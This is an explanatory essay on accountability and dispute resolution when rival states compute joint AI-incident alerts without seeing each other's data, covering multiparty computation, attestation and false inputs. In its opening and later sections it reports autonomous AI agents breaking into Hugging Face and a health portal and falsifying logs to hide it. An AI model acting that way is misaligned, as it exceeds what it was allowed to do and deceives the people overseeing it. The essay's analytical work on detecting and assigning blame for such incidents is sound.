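# Accountability and dispute resolution when no human sees the AI incident data that states share

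## What does a human custodian of incident data answer for?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does serious harm or acts outside the limits its operators set. Governments learn about these incidents from companies, regulators and intelligence services. They keep much of this information secret because a detailed incident report can reveal a vulnerability in a hospital network, the abilities of an unreleased model or how closely one state watches another. This secrecy causes a problem when an incident crosses borders, because each state may hold a piece of evidence that looks minor until someone compares it with the others. One possible remedy is a joint alert, which is a warning computed from the data of several states and issued to all of them.

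VOA, the American state broadcaster, recounts two events of 2026 that suggest what such an alert would have to cover. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The United States and Australia are allies and can share what they know. If the portal had been Chinese, the American and Chinese governments would each have wanted to know what the other had seen, but neither would have wanted to hand over its logs to find out. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers such a case and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack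 was under way.

The traditional solution is a custodian, a person or body that all sides trust to receive their confidential data, judge it and report only a conclusion. But a custodian can leak data or take sides, and rivals may not find one they both accept. A hidden-input system replaces the custodian by computing a joint result without letting any participant or operator see another party's inputs. That leaves no custodian to explain a wrong alert, correct it and answer for it. The literature on that loss is thin, and most of what one can say about it relies on analogies from cryptography, international law and treaty monitoring.

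### A missed alert among three states

Suppose that each week three states, A, B and C, each enter a score from 0 to 10 for the severity of the AI incidents they know about. If the scores add up to 15 or more, all three states receive an alert. (A real system would use much richer data, but sums are easy to follow.) One week, the true scores are 7 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C. They add up to 16, so an alert should go out. But B enters 6, perhaps because an analyst misread a log or a minister didn't want to admit the full severity. The total is then 14, and no alert goes out. This is a missed alert, meaning that there was a qualifying incident but no warning. A false alert is a warning sent when there was no qualifying incident.

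A human custodian would have seen the three numbers, 7, 6 and 1. The result was one point short of the threshold, with a high score from A and a middling one from B, and a careful person would typically make a phone call before signing off on a result like that. In a hidden-input system, nobody sees the numbers, only the result "no alert".

The three states can infer very little from that. A entered 7, so it can infer that B and C together entered 7 or less. Honest entries from B and C would have totaled 9, but A can't know that. C entered 1, so it can infer only that A and B together entered 13 or less. Even if B's officials entered two points too few on purpose, they can infer only that A and C together entered between 0 and 8. The missing two points changed the result only if that total was 7 or 8, so B can't tell whether its wrong number caused a missed alert.

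### How a result comes out when nobody sees the inputs

Secure multiparty computation, one of the two main techniques, is a cryptographic protocol that lets parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. To compute a sum, each party splits its score into random pieces. If State A's score is 7, it picks three numbers that add up to 7 once the hundreds are dropped, such as 52, 81 and 74, which total 207. It keeps the first, sends the second to State B and sends the third to State C. B and C do the same with their own scores.

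| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score, 7 | 52 | 81 | 74 |
| B's entry, 6 | 13 | 40 | 53 |
| C's score, 1 | 95 | 28 | 78 |
| Subtotal, hundreds dropped | 60 | 49 | 5 |

Each piece on its own is a random number. A could have received the same 13 from B if B had entered 8. The subtotals add up to 114, and dropping the hundred gives the correct sum, 14. If the states published the subtotals, everyone would learn the 14, and A could subtract its own 7 to get the combined total for B and C. In a protocol for alerts, the states would therefore also use the split pieces to compare the sum with 15, and reveal only the yes-or-no answer. The secrecy depends on mathematics and, in many protocols, on enough participants refusing to pool their pieces.

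The other technique is trusted hardware, a processor with a sealed area that its operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Each state encrypts its score so that only the sealed area can open it. The program inside adds the scores, compares the sum with 15 and releases the result. This is much faster than the first technique and handles richer data, but the states have to trust the manufacturer and the seal. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded, which each state can check against the program it approved.

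Other tools help the participants hold one another to what they entered. A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that nobody can change the data later unnoticed. B would combine its score with a long random number, run the pair through a one-way function and publish the result before the computation starts. Without the random number, the others could work out the score by trying all eleven possibilities. A zero-knowledge proof then lets B prove a statement about the hidden score, such as that it lies between 0 and 10, without revealing anything else about it.

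In the example, all of these tools work perfectly, but the alert is still missing. B commits to 6, proves that its entry lies between 0 and 10, and sees an attestation that the agreed program ran.

### What counts as accountability

The word "accountable" is so loose that such a system could be called accountable because so much of it can be checked, or unaccountable because no person is in charge. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the word in its everyday political use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify what it did. The forum is the person or body that receives the explanation, can ask questions about it and can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences.

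Several details of the definition matter when the parties are rival states. The forum need not be the actor's superior, so the definition can apply to states A, B and C, which have no common superior. Bovens counts courts, audit offices and even journalists as forums. The actor can be an organisation as well as a person. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. Bovens notes that many ombudsmen get results without any formal power to punish. But he insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. He also says that transparency is not enough, because open records may give a forum the material it needs but don't by themselves create a forum that examines them.

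Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, though Bovens adds that it also serves prevention. An analyst at B who expects questions about a 6 will probably take more care over it.

### What the custodian does

A human custodian between states A, B and C has both roles in Bovens's definition, forum and actor. The custodian is something like a forum for each state that submits a score, and can query or reject that score. The custodian is also an actor who owes the three states together an account of the conclusion. A hidden-input system removes both relationships, but it removes some of the custodian's tasks more fully than others.

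- The custodian checks whether the data is plausible. Part of this survives, because a program can refuse a score of 12 or flag an entry far from a state's usual range. It can only run the tests that someone wrote in advance. A custodian who read in the morning paper that hospitals in B had lost their computers would look twice at a 6, and no one would have had to foresee that.
- The custodian asks follow-up questions. This disappears almost entirely. Designers could have the program request more detail whenever the sum falls just short of 15, but the request would itself be an output, and would tell all who saw it that the sum was close.
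- The custodian explains the conclusion. What survives is the general explanation, which is actually better than most people would give: the rule is public, and the sum was below 15. Nobody can supply the particular one, that A's score was high and B's entry was lower than one would expect.
- The custodian corrects errors. The states can run the computation again with a new entry from B, so correction remains possible in a mechanical sense. But someone has to know that there is an error, and the custodian was the only one placed to notice it from the numbers.
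- The states can dismiss the custodian, or call the custodian to testify. Nothing in the hidden-input system takes this place. One can switch off a processor or replace a protocol, but neither has a post to lose or an oath to break. The people who wrote the rule and who run the machines can still testify. They can describe the design, and they know no more than anyone else about what B entered.

The comparison slightly overstates the custodian's accountability. A custodian who keeps the states' secrets can't justify a conclusion by showing the data either. If state A demands to know why there was no alert, the custodian may be able to say only that the numbers fell short, not whose numbers they were. A then has to take the custodian's word or find a third person whom all sides will allow to look. The custodian's accountability to the states is therefore already incomplete. But the custodian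 does know the inputs, and a forum with enough authority could obtain that knowledge if the matter became grave enough. When a hidden-input system works as designed, no single person has that knowledge.

Each state still knows its own data. The analyst who scored B's week can face questions from B's ministry, parliament or courts, all of which are forums in Bovens's sense. Accountability within each state can therefore remain intact. The risk is to accountability between states, which is what rivals would need a joint system for.

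### The line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line of communication between officials, but nothing they have announced goes as far as a joint alert. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Beijing accepted within the week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel on 26 September, after a three-day summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

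The published terms are short. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, in The Straits Times, is the same except that it uses "AI". At the same summit, the two countries also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The sentence on the channel does not define an incident, set a threshold for reporting one or require either country to answer a call. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in the same article whether the text defines an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash?) "and who sits at each end".

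In a later statement, on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious" incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, describes a channel for major emergencies. It also reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the September round for China and Bessent for the United States, but that doesn't settle who would staff the channel. The two governments set a further round for 27 November to fill in details of the cooperation.

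The most detailed material on what would trigger use of the channel and who would staff it comes from outside experts' expectations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wanted anything involving nuclear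 command to reach the two leaders quickly.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, though according to the Chinese readout both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a later interview in which Bessent said the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. A hidden-input system would not obviously violate such an understanding. Software would compute the alert and officials would decide how to respond, but none of them could inspect the grounds for the warning.

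By Bovens's criteria, the channel is better than a hidden-input system in one respect, because a person at the other end can hear a follow-up question and may look foolish later if the answer was false. But the published wording obliges neither side to explain anything, so one of Bovens's seven elements is missing. Neither official is a custodian, since each serves one side and sees only that side's data. If A and B had only a channel like this, A's official could call and say "we have a 7, what do you have?", which would reveal A's score in order to ask for B's. Triolo touched on this weakness in telling VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how sensitive information is protected. The weakness is the main reason to consider hidden inputs. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a hidden-input system for AI incidents operating between states.

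### Exact checks, or someone to question

A cryptographer will probably think that removing the human custodian improves accountability. A person can misremember how they reached a conclusion, invent a respectable reason for it afterwards, or yield to a bribe or a threat. Questioning them reveals only what they choose to say, and custodians have betrayed their trust before. A protocol with the right proofs leaves evidence that each state can check without trusting anyone. The rule is the same for all three states, and they agreed on it before anyone knew whom it would hurt. If the program had added 7, 6 and 1 and got 13, a check could expose the mistake with near certainty, which no interview could do. On this view, the demand for a person to blame is partly sentimental, because people resort to blame when they can't verify what happened.

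From the perspective of public administration or law, the same system appears to produce conclusions that no one has to defend. A verified transcript is information, and Bovens is explicit that information without a forum and without possible consequences falls short of accountability. A person can also be asked questions that nobody foresaw when designing the check, such as why B's score was so low in a week when its hospitals went dark, or whether 15 was a sensible threshold.

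Both sides are right about the errors they have in mind. Exact checks are very good at detecting departures from the agreed procedure, and questions are good at finding faults in the procedure or its inputs. In the running example, the procedure was flawless but the input was wrong. How much a hidden-input system loses depends on which errors are common, and nobody has enough operating experience with joint alerts to estimate that.

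A defender of hidden inputs could reply that the actor is now B instead of the custodian. B entered the number, B is an organisation that can owe an explanation, and A and C could serve as its forum without a custodian between them. That seems right, and it may be the most promising way to rebuild some accountability, but it requires A or C to suspect that something was wrong with the week's result. They see only the same "no alert" that they would see in a week when nothing had happened.

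## When a joint alert is wrong, which faults can be traced?

Suppose newspapers report, two days after the "no alert", that an AI agent shut down hospitals in B and that related failures had occurred in A. A and C now have a reason to be suspicious. An alert should clearly have gone out, and A's government wants to know why none did. At least six things can make a joint alert wrong, and they leave very different amounts of evidence.

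| What went wrong | Example | Does evidence survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A state departs from the protocol | B announces a wrong subtotal | Yes, and it identifies B, if the protocol includes commitments and proofs |
| A state quits before everyone has the result | B goes silent once it has seen "alert" | The silence is visible, but not the reason for it |
| The code or the hardware is faulty | The program compares the sum with 51 instead of 15 | The code stays open to inspection; a hardware fault may leave no trace |
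| An input is false | B enters 6 instead of 8 | Only in B's own files |
| The agreed rule is a poor one | A enters 10 for a catastrophe, B and C enter 2 each, and the sum is 14 | The rule is known to all, but nobody broke it |
| Everyone behaved correctly | Three honest analysts each give a 5 to a glitch that turns out to be harmless | There is no fault to find |

Cryptographers have focused on parties that deviate from the protocol or quit. How useful their tools are to A, B and C depends partly on how many wrong alerts result from cheating.

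### Ten false alerts a year without a cheat

A hypothetical joint system runs 1,000 checks a year, two of which cover a real incident. It detects 90% of real incidents and raises a false alert in 1% of the other checks. In an average year, it therefore produces 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alerts and 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 false ones. About 85% of its alerts are false, even though nobody lied, quit or wrote bad code.

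The share is so high because real incidents are rare. The 1% error rate applies to 998 checks, while the 90% detection rate applies to only two. The states could make the system stricter in several ways.

| Yearly averages | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false | Missed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 1.8 | 10.0 | 85% | 0.2 |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false positives | 1.8 | 1.0 | 36% | 0.2 |
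| Two independent checks at the original rates, both of which must agree | 1.6 | 0.1 | 6% | 0.4 |

Requiring two independent checks to agree nearly eliminates false alerts, but it leads to one extra missed incident every five or six years. Running the same program twice on the same scores repeats the same mistake, so each state would need a second team of analysts or some other new evidence. A human custodian who telephones B before signing off provides this kind of second check.

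The number of false alerts matters for accountability because rivals tend to suspect each other. If A took every false alert as a sign of manipulation, it would make a baseless accusation about ten times a year. A state that did cause one extra false alert a year could hide it among the ten innocent ones. Exact checks help with both problems because they can rule out tampering with the computation each time, though they can't show why an alert was false.

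### How cryptographers assign blame

Cryptographers define accountability more narrowly than Bovens does, and much more exactly. The paper *Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a general definition for protocols that rely on partly trusted parties such as notaries and election authorities. The definition involves a judge, meaning a procedure that anyone with the right evidence can use to reach a verdict. If misbehaviour causes the protocol to fail to achieve its goal, the judge must blame a party that misbehaved, and it must never blame an honest one.

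A judge could always catch the culprit by blaming everybody, or avoid wronging an honest party by blaming nobody, but it is difficult to meet both requirements at once. When Kuesters and colleagues applied their definition to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, they found one protocol unusable in practice and proposed a repair. They also proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. Someone who can verify a result can find out that it is wrong, but may not find out who caused the error.

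Verdicts also differ in precision. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write a verdict as a logical formula, such as "B misbehaved" or "A misbehaved or B misbehaved". If B misbehaved, both verdicts are true and therefore fair in the paper's sense. But if A and B are rivals, the second settles almost nothing, because each will blame the other. A joint alert system would therefore need what the paper calls individual accountability, where every party that the verdict names misbehaved.

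The cryptographic judge can give a forum a fact that B will find hard to dispute. It is not itself a forum in Bovens's sense, because it has no way to take B's explanation into account or impose consequences. Graf and colleagues expect consequences to follow from contracts, fines or exclusion from future runs, which makes sense for companies that run servers. It is less clear who would fine a state. The other states could exclude B, but they would then lose B's data, which was the reason for inviting it.

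### A state that tampers with the sum

A judge can catch a cheat without reading anyone's score, as the simple version of the example shows. In that version, each state announces a subtotal. This time B honestly enters 8 and splits it into 13, 40 and 55. The subtotals are 60 for A, 49 for B and 7 for C. They add up to 116, or 16 after dropping the hundreds, which is enough for an alert. But B announces 47 instead of 49, so the sum falls to 14 and no alert goes out. This removes the same two points that B removed earlier by entering 6.

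If B announced a subtotal of 47 instead of 49, A and C would not notice without further protection, because both numbers look equally random. To catch this, the states publish commitments to all nine pieces before the run. B holds the pieces 81, 40 and 28. Anyone can combine the commitments to those three pieces into a single commitment to their subtotal, 49, without opening them or learning any of the numbers. When B announces its subtotal, it has to open the combined commitment, and it can't open it to 47. The judge sees the failed opening and blames B, but doesn't learn whether B's score was 8 or 2.

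In *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (2022), Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues built a complete protocol along these lines. It also handles multiplication, and therefore comparisons such as "is the sum at least 15?". All messages go onto a bulletin board, a shared public record, and the judge needs only that record. They prove that the protocol meets a three-part definition of public accountability, with a negligible chance of error in each part. The judge blames only corrupt parties, any result the judge accepts is correct, and if there is no result, the judge names enough parties to account for the failure.

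The designers choose how many states count as "enough." In a three-state system, they could require all three to cooperate before anything is revealed. Two states could then never pool their pieces to read the third one's score, but a single state could stop the alert by refusing to cooperate, and the judge would name it. If the designers instead let any two states complete the computation, one state could no longer block the alert, and if the run still failed, the judge would have to name at least two culprits. But any two states that colluded could read the third one's data. The second setting is probably better for allies. Rivals who joined only because nobody would see their data are likely to prefer the first, and to accept that each of them can stop the system.

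### A state that quits

In many fast protocols, a party can also cheat by sending garbage, or nothing, at the right moment. The computation then stops, and the honest parties may not know who caused it. When Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, began a systematic study of the problem in 2014, they pointed out that a single party could do this again and again without anyone even accusing it. Identifiable abort is the guarantee that if a protocol stops without a result, the honest parties agree on at least one party that cheated. The classic way to achieve it works like this:

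1. Each state commits to its score and to the random numbers that it will use.
2. It broadcasts every message to all the others, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from the committed values and the rules of the protocol.
3. The others check each proof. If a proof fails or a message is missing, all of them see the same failure.
4. The honest states stop and record the same name.

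The broadcast is essential because without it, B could send a valid message to A and an invalid one to C. C would then accuse B, but A would see no reason to do so, and B could claim that C was lying.

Proving every step in this way is slow. The 2024 paper *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, by Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, describes a more efficient approach that suits states that want to keep their data secret. Much of the work in a modern protocol happens before anyone enters any data, when the parties jointly produce the random numbers that will later mask their inputs. At that stage the random numbers are the only secrets, and each party commits to its own. If the preparation breaks down, the parties open certain commitments in a fixed order, and the honest ones can replay the exchange to find the first party that broke the rules. Opening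 the commitments is harmless because nobody will use those random numbers again. In the later phase, which involves real data, the parties have to open only certain checking keys, so B could clear itself without revealing its 6.

According to Cohen and colleagues, their changes to two standard building blocks add about 50% to the data sent and three rounds of messages when nothing goes wrong, and about 100% and six rounds if the protocol stops. These figures are relative to versions of the same building blocks that stop without naming anybody.

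Cohen and colleagues concede that a small, closed group may not need any of this, since its members can investigate a failure by other means. A, B and C are such a group, and their officials could telephone each other after a failed run, perhaps on a line like the one that Washington and Beijing have announced. But B's official could say that the connection had dropped, and A would have no way to check. Identifiable abort doesn't completely solve this problem either. The protocol of Ishai and colleagues runs in rounds, and its guarantee that no honest party gets the blame depends on each message arriving by the start of the next round. If somebody cuts B's cable, B's message will be missing, and the others will record B as the party at fault even though it was honest.

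There is a more basic limit that proofs cannot remove. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) considers two computers that try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages. At every point, each computer has a fallback, the bit it would choose if the other stopped sending messages. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message but must agree more often than chance by the last, so at some point one computer must have information about the outcome before the other does. A cheat can follow the protocol, check its own fallback before each message, and quit either immediately or one round later, depending on whether the fallback is the bit the cheat wants.

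Cleve defined 4r + 1 cheats of this type for a protocol with r rounds and averaged their effects. If two honest computers agree with probability ½ + ε, at least one of the cheats can push the other computer's bit away from fifty-fifty by ε/(4r + 1) or more. With ten rounds and perfect agreement, ε is ½ and the push is at least 1/82, or 1.2 percentage points. The guaranteed minimum shrinks with more rounds but never reaches zero, and the cheat needs no more computing power than an honest party. Cleve extended the proof to larger groups by dividing them into two camps, so the limit applies whenever half of the participants may be dishonest.

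*Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*, by Baum, Orsini and colleagues, explains that a protocol cannot in general guarantee that everyone gets the result if most of the parties may be dishonest. Most protocols for that situation therefore let a dishonest party learn the result first and then stop the run.

This is serious for a system between two rivals, such as the United States and China, because a single dishonest state is half of the participants. B could learn that the combined data justified an alert, stop responding, and prepare its own networks while A waited. A would know that B had quit, but not what B had seen. Ishai and colleagues suggest excluding the cheat and restarting, which works in larger groups, but with only two states, A would have no one to restart with.

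The states could agree in advance that a failed run counts as an alert, so that B could no longer suppress a warning by quitting. But either state could then cause a false alert by unplugging a machine. Since the system would already produce about ten false alerts a year without any tampering, officials may not take one more very seriously.

### Why an outsider is harder to convince

If only A and B take part and B goes silent, A doesn't need cryptography to know that B quit. But A's parliament, its allies and any international tribunal weren't part of the exchange, so they have only the two states' accusations against each other to go on.

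Graf and colleagues express this as a difference between a local judge, who relies partly on what one participant privately knows, and a public judge, who uses only what everyone can see. In their online voting example, a voter who has cast a ballot can see that it is missing from the public list. She then knows that something is wrong, but nobody else can tell whether she is lying. Likewise, in the protocol of Ishai and colleagues, each participant checks the others' signatures with its own secret key. The check may make A certain that B cheated, but an outsider doesn't have A's key and, if A produced one, would have to take A's word that it was genuine.

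An outsider also has to be more suspicious than a participant. State A knows that at least one party is honest, because it knows its own conduct, and many protocols depend on this assumption. A tribunal or a newspaper can't rule out that all three states have agreed to hide an embarrassing incident, so it needs evidence that is reliable even if every participant is corrupt.

Public auditability is meant to let anyone holding the protocol's transcript check that the output was computed correctly. Baum, Damgård and Orlandi introduced one of the first versions in 2014, in which the auditor had to check the entire transcript. Veeningen showed in 2017 how a short proof could replace the transcript, and *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built on that approach. For the joint alert, each state would publish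 a commitment to its score. The states would run the hidden computation, then use the same hidden pieces to jointly prove that the published answer follows from the committed scores under the agreed rule. An auditor would need only the commitments, the rule, the answer and the proof. If all the machines were corrupt, they could still leak the secrets, but the auditor would detect a wrong answer.

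The proof depends on public numbers generated from a secret, and anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. If each state contributes a secret of its own, a forger would need all of them. With earlier designs of this type, the states would have to repeat this process every time they changed the program, even to fix a bug. The design by Kanjalkar and colleagues requires it only once. This would matter for joint alerts because the states would probably revise the threshold after a few bad experiences.

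In tests with 32 servers and a computation of more than a million elementary constraints, a proof of about 1.5 kilobytes took about 678 seconds to produce and less than 40 milliseconds to check. In a smaller example, an auction with 125 bidders, the proof took about 20 seconds out of a total of four minutes, and making the auction auditable slowed the whole run by about 10%. The tests used simulated network delays and left out the preparation done before the inputs arrive, so a real deployment would take longer.

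Rivinius and colleagues report a much larger slowdown. They compared their protocol with SPDZ, which detects cheating but doesn't identify the cheat. Their test ran a small neural network with about 118,000 multiplications on three servers, any two of which could finish the computation. The phase that handles the real inputs took 20 times as long as SPDZ's when there was no network delay and 11 times as long with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Each party sent 17.5 mebibytes per evaluation, compared with 3.6 for SPDZ.

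These figures are compatible with the 10% from Kanjalkar and colleagues. SPDZ is a very fast baseline, so any addition looks large, and the system from Rivinius and colleagues also identifies the culprits, while the auditor of the auction learns only whether the result is right. Adding three scores and comparing the sum with 15 is a far smaller task than running a neural network, so either system would easily be fast enough for a weekly alert, or even one every few hours. The overhead would begin to matter if the states wanted to feed in raw incident logs, which is also when they would be most tempted to use trusted hardware instead.

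### What an attestation proves

With trusted hardware, a single machine reads all the inputs, and its attestation is the evidence that it behaved properly. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and certifies the key. When a program loads into the sealed area, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the code, a short value that would change if anyone altered a single instruction, and signs it with that key. A, B and C can each calculate the fingerprint of the program they approved and compare it with the signed one.

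If everything works, a matching attestation proves that a genuine processor loaded the approved program. It doesn't prove that the program is free of bugs or that the scores are true. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone receives the result, because whoever has the machine can shut it down or withhold the message. The states can reduce this last problem by having the program sign a result after every check, including "no alert", so that a missing result is noticeable.

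An outsider can check an attestation too, which is an advantage over evidence that depends on a participant's secret key. But both the outsider and the participants have to trust that the manufacturer's design is sound, that it has certified keys only for real processors, and that no government has made it do otherwise. The best-known makers of such processors for servers, Intel and AMD, are American. Chinese officials who accepted an attestation from one of them would be trusting a firm subject to American law, and American officials would presumably have the same concern about a Chinese processor.

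The states also have to trust whoever holds the machine. Security research published in 2025 indicates that attestation from widely used server processors is not reliable evidence when an adversary has physical access to the machine. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider may tolerate this risk, since the provider would be ruined if customers caught it tampering. A hidden-input system for rival states would operate under the conditions in which this evidence is weakest, unless they could agree on where to put the machine.

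The states might put the machine in a neutral country under joint guard. That could work, but all sides would have to trust the guards, and the system was supposed to make such trusted people unnecessary. Each state could instead run its own copy and compare results, so that a false result from one machine would stand out. But every copy reads all the inputs, so one broken seal would expose everybody's data, and machines in three capitals would mean three seals to protect.

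A dishonest attestation is also harder to discover afterwards than a dishonest subtotal. In the example with commitments, B's 47 fails a check that anyone can repeat, but if someone has obtained a processor's signing key, a false attestation passes the same checks as a true one. A judge who relied on it could clear the culprit or blame an innocent state. States that want the speed of trusted hardware could also have the machine produce a mathematical proof of its calculation. The proof would protect the result even if the seal failed, but it would not protect the secrets.

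### When every check comes back clean

Suppose A's investigators have the transcript from the week of the missed alert. Every proof is valid, nobody quit, and the judge blames no one. The computation did produce "no alert" from the committed scores, so the miss must have come from a fault in the code, a false input, a poor rule or bad luck.

A fault in the code is the easiest of these to investigate, because the program is the same for everyone and doesn't have to be secret. A's programmers can test it on invented scores. If they find that it compares the sum with 51, the cause is obvious, and the people who wrote and approved the program can answer for it. Proofs of correct computation don't prevent such mistakes, since they only confirm that the machines carried out the program as written. They may even introduce new ones. Kanjalkar and colleagues had to write their application twice, once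 for the hidden computation and once for the proof, and two versions of a rule can differ.

Finding a bug doesn't show that it changed that week's result. To check, the states could run a corrected program on the scores they had already committed to and see whether the result changes. The method of Kanjalkar and colleagues allows this because it remains secure when the parties choose the program after committing to their inputs. All the states would have to cooperate and to have kept the random numbers that open their commitments.

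The states can't tell from one wrong alert whether the rule is poor or they were unlucky, but they might be able to tell from a long series. If the designers promised a false-positive rate of 1% and the states count 20 false alerts in a year instead of about 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, and somebody should review the rule. Missed alerts are much harder to count. At 90% detection, the system misses one incident every five years on average. If the true rate were only 50%, it would miss one a year, and the states would need several years to be reasonably sure of the difference. They would also need another way to learn of the missed incidents, often from the state with the most reason not to disclose them.

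A false input, such as B's 6, also passes every check. If B wants to prevent an alert, it can announce a wrong subtotal, which leaves proof against it, or quit, which everyone can see. It can also enter a 6, in which case the only evidence stays in its own offices. Better proofs about the computation therefore give a dishonest government more reason to lie about its score rather than cheat in the computation.

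## What if a state enters false or incomplete data?

When B enters 6 instead of 8, the proof attached to "no alert" correctly shows that the numbers in the three commitments add up to less than 15. It doesn't show whether hospitals in B lost their computers. A better proof of the computation couldn't show that either, because the computation starts from the number B entered.

Cryptographers know about this gap and mostly leave it open on purpose. They usually define security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary trusted party who collects the inputs, computes the result and returns it. A protocol is secure if a cheating participant can do no more harm in it than they could with the trusted party. In the formal model of *MPC for Tech Giants (GMPC)* (2022), a corrupt participant may send the trusted party any value from the permitted range, and the trusted party uses it. By this standard,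 B's 6 isn't an attack. Unlike the human custodian, the imaginary trusted party never contacts anyone to check a value. Blanton and Jeong (2018), in *Improved Signature Schemes for Secure Multi-Party Computation with Certified Inputs*, note that traditional security models don't cover guaranteeing truthful inputs, even when they allow for malicious participants.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a talk for an arms-control meeting, Marleau (2015) points out that an inspector wants confidence that a relevant measurement took place and that the result is true. A zero-knowledge proof about a number doesn't provide that confidence by itself.

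A state can also enter false data to spy on the others. If the states published the sum, B could enter 6 instead of 8, see a total of 14, and add back the missing two to get the true total of 16, while A and C relied on the wrong one. Publishing only "alert" or "no alert" prevents this, but B can still learn about the others' data by choosing what it enters. By entering 10, it learns whether A and C together entered at least 5, and by entering 5, whether they entered at least 10.

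### Lies, slips, omissions and ignorance

B's number can be wrong for several reasons:

- B lies. Its analyst wrote 8 in the file, and a minister changed it to 6.
- B makes an honest mistake. The analyst misread a log and believes that 6 is right.
- B leaves something out. It had two incidents, scored the smaller one correctly as 6 and didn't mention the other.
- B doesn't know. A company hid the failure from its regulator, or an agent covered its tracks, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do.

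A and C can't tell why an entry is false or incomplete, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. The threat of punishment may stop a minister from changing an 8 to a 6, but it won't help an analyst who has misread a log.

Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* distinguishes correct data from complete data. Inspectors under a disarmament treaty can assess correctness one piece of equipment at a time, but they have to assess completeness for the whole system. A perfect sensor correctly measures what happens at its location, but it can't show that there are enough sensors or that they are in the right places.

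### A sensor that neither side can forge

An authenticated input is data signed by its source so that others can detect later changes. If a machine signed state B's data before any official saw it, a minister could no longer alter the data unnoticed.

Nuclear test monitoring has the best-developed version of this idea. In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy*, Gustavus Simmons (1988) drew together nearly two decades of work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The instruments sit on the territory of a host, and a monitor wants to know whether the host is breaking the treaty. Each presumes that the other will cheat. The host might doctor the data to hide a test, and the monitor might invent data to accuse the host of one.

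Ross Anderson describes the seismic version in *Nuclear Command and Control*. It works roughly like this:

1. One side builds several sensor packages, and the other dismantles a sample of them to look for hidden functions.
2. Engineers fit the sensors into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole at the host's test site and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would register most attempts to tamper with them.
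3. Once both sides have sealed a package, it generates its own secret signing key. No official ever holds the key, so neither government can disown a record later by claiming that a defector forged it.
4. The package signs its readings, about 100 million bits a day.
5. Inspectors turn up at random to check the equipment.

In an older kind of authentication, both sides share a secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. The seismic design uses digital signatures, which outsiders can check but not forge. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, another Sandia report, recommends digital signatures for all critical stations in a multilateral system.

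Simmons's own solution was to chain several authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. A forgery then escapes detection only if all the parties collude, and no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data. A third party can also check that the data is authentic, so a tribunal could start from readings that neither the host nor the monitor can plausibly repudiate. A and C have much less to go on when they suspect B's 6.

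Simmons's design depends on two things that a joint alert system lacks. He assumed that a working system for collecting the data already existed, and dealt only with what someone might do to the data afterwards. He also let every participant read everything, whereas A, B and C joined because nobody would see their data.

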